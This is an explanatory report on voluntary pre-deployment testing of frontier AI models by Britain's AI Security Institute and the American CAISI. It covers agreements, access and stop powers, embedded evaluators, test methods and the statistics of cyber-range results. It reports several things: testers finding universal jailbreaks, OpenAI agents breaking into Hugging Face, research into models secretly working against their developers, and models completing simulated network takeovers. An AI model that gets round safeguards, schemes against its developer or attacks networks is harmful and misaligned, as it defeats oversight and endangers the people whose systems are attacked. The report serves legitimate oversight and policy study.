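# Voluntary pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models, and when it would give way to binding regulation

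## What voluntary pre-deployment testing is and who does it

In voluntary pre-deployment testing, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer lets an outside body examine a new model before customers or the public can use it. In Britain this body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models but does not regulate companies. No British law requires a company to take part or to act on the findings.

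In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson in LBC's report *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In this kind of test, the developer (the company that trained the model) gives AISI's staff access to it before release. The staff try to find out what harm the model could help someone do and how well its protections hold, then share their findings with the developer, which can act on them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, gives the example of a company that strengthens its protections after hearing which attacks to guard against. The developer alone then decides whether to release the model, when, and to whom. AISI does not pass or fail models. Its staff thought the science "too nascent" for a test to certify that a system is safe.

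Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, had withheld its latest model from AISI. Testing was voluntary, so each company could decide whether to share its model.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GPT-6 Astra was one in September 2026. A program that only reads X-rays does not qualify, however well it reads them, because it does a single job. The frontier moves quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models' success on apprentice-level cyber security tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, so a leading 2023 model would have looked weak by 2025. AISI has therefore had to predict which models would be worth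 testing. In its first year it looked for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power that went into training as one rough guide. Its staff conceded that this could miss other risky systems. A small model trained on dangerous biological data would be an obvious example.

Pre-deployment testing here means examination of a model by someone outside the developer before release. This excludes OpenAI's own checks on Astra and AISI's extensive work on models already on the market. Outside testing is useful partly because a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, since it also chooses which risks to look for. A government tester can also use knowledge about weapons and hostile groups that the state would not share with a company. Testing before release allows faults to be fixed before anyone exploits them.

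Safeguards are measures to keep a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, and add a filter that blocks the answer if the refusal fails. Testers attack these safeguards, looking among other things for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find one had grown roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still succeeded, and every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass.

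Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, often well before any public release. For example, engineers might use an unreleased model to write the code for its successor. A test timed to the public launch may come after months of such use. AISI's staff saw this gap early and wrote that a more sophisticated approach would test models at intervals across their whole life, including during training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November 2026 and proposed a legal duty to assess the risks before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

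An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose parameters (the numbers produced by training) anyone can download. A tester's warning can change what the public gets only before such a model is released, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and anyone who has a copy can try to strip out its safeguards. Customers reach a closed model such as Astra through a service that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release.

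### Agreement, footing, access and stopping

In late 2026 the House of Lords was considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure on the security of essential services. Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments that Mondaq, a legal commentary site, described as linked to "statutory" powers for AISI. That could mean that an Act of Parliament would name the institute and list its functions, that the institute could demand a model from a company, or that it could block one. A government can adopt any of these reforms without the others.

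To distinguish them, suppose that a developer called Halden has shared its last three models with AISI before release. Its fourth model is stronger than anything on the market and is due to launch in three weeks. AISI asks for access, but Halden declines because it doesn't want a delay when a rival is about to launch.

A voluntary agreement is a written understanding on testing that a developer may leave or decline to apply without legal penalty. If that is all that exists, the government can only try to persuade. Officials can ask again. A minister can telephone the chief executive or tell Parliament that Halden has refused, which has some force if Halden cares about its reputation or wants government contracts. AISI can also wait for the launch and test the public version, but by then everyone else has it too. It cannot fine Halden or order it to do anything. When reporters asked about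 Anthropic in September, the Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. A government that depends on goodwill has reason to speak this way, since a public quarrel could lose it access to the next model too.

Now suppose that Parliament put AISI on a statutory footing, with an Act that established it in law and set out its functions. This would change almost nothing for Halden, which could still refuse testing even if the Act said that AISI's function is to test frontier models. The Act would protect the institute from ministers, because a later government that wanted to close it or take away its testing work would have to change the law. AISI has no such protection at present. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it from one department to another as part of a wider reorganisation, without needing an Act.

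Halden's position would change under an access power, which is a legal power to require a developer to provide a model, or information about it, for testing. AISI, or a regulator acting with it, could serve a notice with a deadline, and Halden would face a penalty for ignoring it. Suppose Halden complies and the testers break its safeguards in an afternoon. They can tell Halden and ministers, and also the public if the law lets them publish. The government learns about the model, and the company may be embarrassed, but the release decision stays with Halden, which can still launch on the planned day.

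Only a stop power takes that decision away from Halden. This is a legal power to delay, restrict or end a model's training, release or operation. The government could order Halden to hold the launch until the company has repaired the safeguards, or to limit the model to a few vetted customers. The law could grant a stop power without an access power, but a minister would then have to rely on Halden's own documents or on rumour, and would probably either never use the stop power or use it badly. A stop power that covers only public release would let Halden keep using the model internally, and one that takes effect after an open-weight release would come too late to recall the copies.

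Actual proposals tend to combine these elements. Amodei's outline pairs independent safety testing with government authority to block models that the tests show to be unsafe, so it includes both access and stopping. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and turning AISI into the regulator that enforces the ban. AISI would then no longer be a research body that companies let in by choice. Calls to "give AISI powers" often overlook how hard it may be for an institute to keep developers' confidence while it holds powers over them.

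### How the institute came to the Cabinet Office

On 2 November 2023, as it closed the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's British government turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to the government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, AISI was to test new frontier models before and after release, and to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to humanity's complete loss of control over AI. The government created it by administrative decision, with support from companies whose models it would test, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

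By the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments had begun to discuss how to respond to test results. At the summit, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability that would be unacceptable without measures to reduce the danger. In its first year, AISI published results for four large language models and carried out several pre-deployment tests.

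The AI Safety Institute got its current name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said its work would not change, but its remit did narrow on paper. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias, which the founding announcement had explicitly included.

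Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up that department. On 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that other departments would take over the old department's functions and that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy. The Cabinet Office was already answering press questions on AISI's behalf in September, but AISI's own website is out of date. When AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November, the page's footer still placed AISI in the old department.

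The move put AISI nearer to the Prime Minister but gave it no authority over companies. On the day of the letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The 10 Downing Street release *We need to draw a line in the sand* also cites £500 million from the Budget for frontier model testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no figure for testing alone. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. Labour had promised binding regulation in its manifesto, but the government had introduced no such bill by December 2025.

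### The American centre and the developers

AISI's American counterpart has a similar origin and also works by agreement. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards American competitiveness and foreign threats, as the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes. It has since been renamed again, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISI remains the more familiar name, and the centre was still using it when it made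 new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

CAISI does so on about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A second Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that the centre had no permanent leader by November 2026, and that two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. NIST has issued guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, so the story slightly overstates the change when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress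 began asking in August about the disappearance of the centre's public reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Those reports are the greater loss for anyone trying to judge whether testing works.

The other parties to the agreements are a small group of companies. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, led by Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, chaired by Sir Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok. Microsoft builds its own models and also sells access to other companies' models. Meta, which owns Facebook, is the large American company most closely associated with releasing open-weight models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train highly capable models, many of them open-weight.

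The directors of AISI, which runs the tests, told Burnham in their letter that they knew of "no reliable evidence" that today's safety methods would be good enough for much more powerful models, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain relies on voluntary agreements, guidance and existing law for frontier models, with no legal duties written specifically for them. This raises three questions. Do developers hand over their models in time and act on what the testers find? If they don't, what would show that voluntary testing isn't working, and could a government say in advance how much evidence would be enough? And what could replace it? Binding regulation, meaning legal duties with a body to enforce them and a penalty for breach, could require anything from a single incident report to official approval before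 every release.

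## What the testing agreements contain and why developers sign them

In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and published all three. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI, signed for the government. Each memorandum is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, and contains very little about testing.

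### The British memoranda

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns public services, such as how AI tools might help people find government information online. Under the one clause that covers AISI, Anthropic and DSIT will continue a research collaboration with the institute to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. The clause contains nothing about access to unreleased models.

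OpenAI agreed to even looser terms five months later. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the government will work together on security risks, which "may include" a wider partnership with AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum also covers data centres and the use of advanced AI in justice, defence and education.

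Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment on access. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months from December 2025, the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to share information on signs of accelerating AI progress and on emerging security risks. But the memorandum does not define "priority" or "technical access". Google DeepMind could meet the commitment by sending a model just before launch with every filter running or two months early with the filters removed, but testers would learn far more from the second.

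AISI and Google DeepMind also agreed a separate research memorandum. According to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared data, joint publications and work on two initial topics: monitoring models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and AI's effect on the economy. The joint publications are research papers, so the terms covering them don't settle who may publish test results.

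No published British document answers that question, or specifies when a developer must supply a model, how long AISI may keep it, or whether AISI gets a version without safeguards. Since AISI does test models, the working terms must be in unpublished contracts or in understandings between its staff and each company. The memoranda allow for such contracts, as each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements. The government also doesn't publish the list of tested models. In January 2026, after Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

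Developers have sometimes given testers much more access than the memoranda provide for. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI non-public versions of its models in 2025, including "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse dangerous requests. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, the program that watches for misuse. OpenAI provided this access voluntarily and could withhold it for its next model.

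### The American agreements

The American texts are also unpublished, but the government has described them in more detail. The first two are memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risk. This is more definite than any of the British wording, though the announcement doesn't define a "major" model or set a deadline for handing one over.

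The Trump administration has since renegotiated both agreements. A spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The stated purpose of the changes was to align the agreements with the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but officials did not publish them.

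On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of how such testing works. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

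"Frequently" describes a habit, however, so an outsider cannot tell whether xAI, for example, has agreed to hand over a model without safeguards or is merely free to do so. The announcement also does not specify what CAISI must keep confidential or whether a developer can block publication. The two governments can at least share results. Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared its results with the American institute.

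President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement, inviting developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence, preclearance or a permit, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026). A classified threshold determines which models it covers. Officials finalised the testing framework under the order in August but had not released it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reviewed the framework with the White House. Smaller developers were unhappy that it stayed private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

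The order affects Britain because it gives the American government access first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an exclusive American preview before any other "trusted partner" gets access. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). British ministers had no published agreement that let them insist on earlier access.

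### What a signature does not commit a developer to

A company that signs a memorandum like Google DeepMind's faces no legal penalty if it launches a model without fixing the problems AISI found, or withholds its next model from AISI. Halden, the imaginary developer from the previous section, has the same freedom.

The government has other ways to put pressure on a developer, chiefly as a customer, but it has partly given up that leverage. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for contracts. Procurement law might well require something similar, and the clause protects the company's rivals from favouritism, but it also prevents ministers from offering a contract as a reward for early access.

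AISI has not publicly asked for more than this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, just after the American request lapsed, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

### Why a company would agree

Developers get free testing from skilled attackers, and they would much rather hear of a serious flaw from a government tester than from a criminal. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, it found two new flaws that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. In testing that product and GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen further vulnerabilities.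 CyberScoop reported that one jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it.

Some of this expertise is hard to buy. Anthropic said that governments have deep knowledge of cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (the study of who might attack a system and how).

Testing also helps developers sell their models. Anthropic mentioned AISI's test in its launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its co-founder Jack Clark said two months later that work with the American institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". A bank or hospital choosing a supplier may find that reassuring, perhaps more than it should, since AISI does not certify models as safe. The British memoranda also give developers closer ties to the government, a large customer. Anthropic describes a Claude-based assistant for the GOV.UK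 website as one of the first major results of its 2025 memorandum.

The wish to avoid law is harder to document, because companies seldom announce it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the first American agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported that Sam Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement, saying it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", though he didn't mention California. A company that may face different laws in different states has an obvious reason to prefer one federal agreement that it can leave. This motive can't be the whole explanation, at least for Anthropic, whose chief executive now wants legal duties on companies like his own.

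Developers have to weigh these benefits against delay. The White House first proposed a review period of 90 days and cut it to 30 over concerns that the original order could hinder American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Even 30 days is long in an industry where the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", as David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. A company that waits a month may launch after a rival has released something better.

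Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets. A tester who examines how a company trained its model may learn information that would be valuable to competitors. The same information is often relevant to how dangerous the model is, so a company can have a genuine commercial reason to withhold something a tester needs.

Finally, a company that lets testers in loses some control over what the public hears. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest cyber attack test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI had to explain that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The story was awkward for OpenAI, which had launched GPT-6.2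 Astra two weeks earlier.

### The price of depending on goodwill

AISI depends on developers for access to new models more than they depend on it for testing. If Anthropic stops cooperating, it loses some free advice, but AISI loses early access to one of the most capable systems in the world. Even without a threat from any company, AISI's directors know when they decide what to publish that they might lose access over a harsh report, and that telling the developer privately would probably get the flaw fixed anyway. Each such decision may be sensible, but the public ends up hearing less than the testers know.

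The clearest evidence that concern about access can affect what evaluators publish comes from outside government. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let two nonprofit groups, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, investigate. The visit was planned for two days but took six, over three trips. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters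 that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

AISI is in a stronger position than these nonprofits because it has public money and the Prime Minister's attention. But its government wants more from the developers than test access. The memoranda that mention AISI also cover public services and investment in data centres, so a minister who hopes for a new data centre has a further reason to avoid a dispute with the developers.

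The Zero Energy results count against the claim that AISI keeps quiet to please developers. AISI named the models and called the pace of progress "striking". It warned that its findings were "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). However, the test was run with the safeguards switched off, and the finding was about capability, which is what OpenAI sells. A report that a named company had launched a model against AISI's advice would be much harder to publish, and a better test of AISI's independence.

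Defenders of the voluntary system reply that willing companies may give testers access that a legal requirement would not secure. They argue that a company that wants help will have its engineers meet the testers, explain how the filters work and provide variants of its systems that no official would have known to request, whereas a company that receives a legal notice will probably pass it to its lawyers, who will supply only what it requires. Experience in 2025 supports this. Burges Salmon attributes the more sophisticated discoveries and faster fixes partly to deep access and sustained contact, and Anthropic drew the same lesson from its own work with government testers.

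This is a good argument about the depth of access when a company is willing, but it is weaker when the company is unwilling or the US government asks it to wait. No one has compared the two approaches, because Britain has never had a legal power to require access to frontier models. Companies might continue to cooperate generously if the government had such a power and rarely used it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that AISI should develop other work, such as helping British testing firms to grow, because they think it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. The other work would make AISI less vulnerable if a company refused it access, but it wouldn't help the government learn anything about the model that the company had withheld.

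### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and uses its models, so they might catch problems during internal deployment that a test before launch would miss. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

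Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, which also calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

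By mid-October Anthropic had also given a six-person team from METR employee-level access. METR has no comparable business with Anthropic to protect, but six people can review only a limited amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He thought the METR team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

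Control over publication soon became the main dispute. Reuters reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

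The same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk, and one of the three said former colleagues were now afraid to talk.

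On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

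The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. METR had proposed a broader survey that would have included internal incidents. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is arguably the task embedded evaluators are best placed to do.

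The publication rules are more encouraging. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Neither the British nor the American government has published rules this specific about its own tests.

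## How a test is run and what its result can show

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) do much of the work on a test before they see the model. They may get access only shortly before a launch, so they design and review their experiments in advance and draft the report that will contain the results. AISI calls this practice preregistration and described it in its October 2024 account of its methods. The advance documents set out which risks the test covers, how staff will score it and what kinds of claim the results could support. Staff can finalise the prompts and tool settings only once they have the model.

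AISI decides at this stage what to test for. Its staff start from a risk model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to real harm, and try to make the test resemble it. If the concern is misuse by someone with no training, the prompts should read like a novice's, and testers may take them from recorded conversations with novices. Testers can easily end up measuring something simpler to score than the harm itself. Nobody can safely check whether a model would help start an epidemic, so testers use harmless stand-in tasks and have to show that results on these track results on the dangerous one. AISI also found that scores varied greatly between branches of cyber security, so a weak result in one is poor evidence about the others.

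### The model and the access

The developer decides which version of the model to send. It keeps adjusting the model until launch, and often afterwards, saving copies called checkpoints. Testers may have only days with the final checkpoint, so those who want several weeks have to accept an earlier one, which may be weaker than the one customers get. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model that is available early and resembles the final one. It considers how closely the two must match an open scientific question.

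The developer also decides how much access testers get to the system. AISI wants the version the public will get and a helpful-only version. It also wants to switch the filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task). Without this access, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it. Testers also need to talk to the company's engineers and see its internal results, or they may waste days rediscovering how to get good work out of the model.

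AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its test questions. If a developer's servers recorded the questions, the company could learn what the test contains, and the questions might end up in the training data for its next model.

### The time allowed

The developer's launch date usually limits the time for testing. In 2024 AISI planned its work in tiers, each more thorough than the last. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks tuning the model by hand and trying new attacks. A large jump in capability requires several more weeks, with outside experts trying to attack the model and perhaps a trial in which people attempt a task with and without it. A model that raised concern at every tier would therefore take more than a month to test, longer than the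 30 days in President Trump's order.

AISI may have had much less time to test GPT-6 Astra. On 9 September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that AISI had tested the model "only last week". OpenAI published its safety documentation for the launch, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September. The spokesperson may have been referring only to the end of a longer test. If not, AISI had a few days with a model that OpenAI had placed at the highest level of its cyber risk scale.

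Short testing windows also work poorly for today's models. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete a single attack. Testers can run many copies at once, but they still have to read what the copies did, and they may discover a fault in the set-up only after the test has run for days.

### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do. Testers improve the prompts, fine-tune the model if the developer allows it, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. With a scaffold, a model asked how to break into a network can work on the network for hours instead of just writing an answer. The testers choose the methods, but their choices depend on how much access and time the developer gives them.

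Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. After release, thousands of people will try tools and prompts that no tester thought of. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune the model on the tasks they use to score it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

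A test's result also depends on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, the model may read and write, which testers normally cap. In a 2026 summary of its work on this problem, AISI reported that a higher cap changes a model's measured capability and even how fast the frontier appears to be moving. A capped test therefore shows what a model can do at that level of spending, and an attacker who can spend more may get more out of the model.

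### Ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview

AISI uses several kinds of capability test. The simplest are question sets, where another model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model must break into a target computer to find a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. The most demanding tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack.

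In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on both kinds of cyber task, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each of the model's attempts had a budget of 100 million tokens.

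Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when the budget ran out.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the machinery, so AISI could not tell how well it would attack the machinery itself.

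The Last Ones was also easier than many real targets. The network had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also instructed the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

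A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had also given this checkpoint to its partners. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so anyone who relied on the April result would have underestimated the model the partners were using.

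### How much ten runs can show

Six successes look like twice as many as three, but with so few attempts luck plays a large part. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples statisticians often use the Wilson method. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of runs, and z the constant 1.96 that goes with 95 per cent, the limits are

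[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the April result, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The middle of the interval is 0.356 and the margin on each side is 0.248, which gives limits of about 11 and 60 per cent. Mythos Preview's true success rate under these conditions could have been anywhere in that range.

The same calculation gives these intervals for AISI's published range results. AISI tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, between the two versions of Mythos Preview, and later built Zero Energy, a harder range.

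| Model and range | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview, May, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The first three intervals overlap heavily. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and this is further reason to believe it was better. Step counts help too, because testers learn more from knowing that a run stopped at step 22 than from knowing only that it failed.

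These numbers are a reason to worry about writing a test score into law. If a rule applied to any model that finishes The Last Ones at least half the time, ten runs would not have been enough to determine whether it covered either version of Mythos Preview.

Safety is harder to establish, because a model can pass every run and still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n, so a record of n runs without a failure still allows a failure rate of up to about 3/n. For 300 runs the limit is about 1 per cent, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

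One per cent is a high limit for a product with millions of users. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $5 million for a single scenario. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, and repeating them would not make them more realistic.

### A harder network

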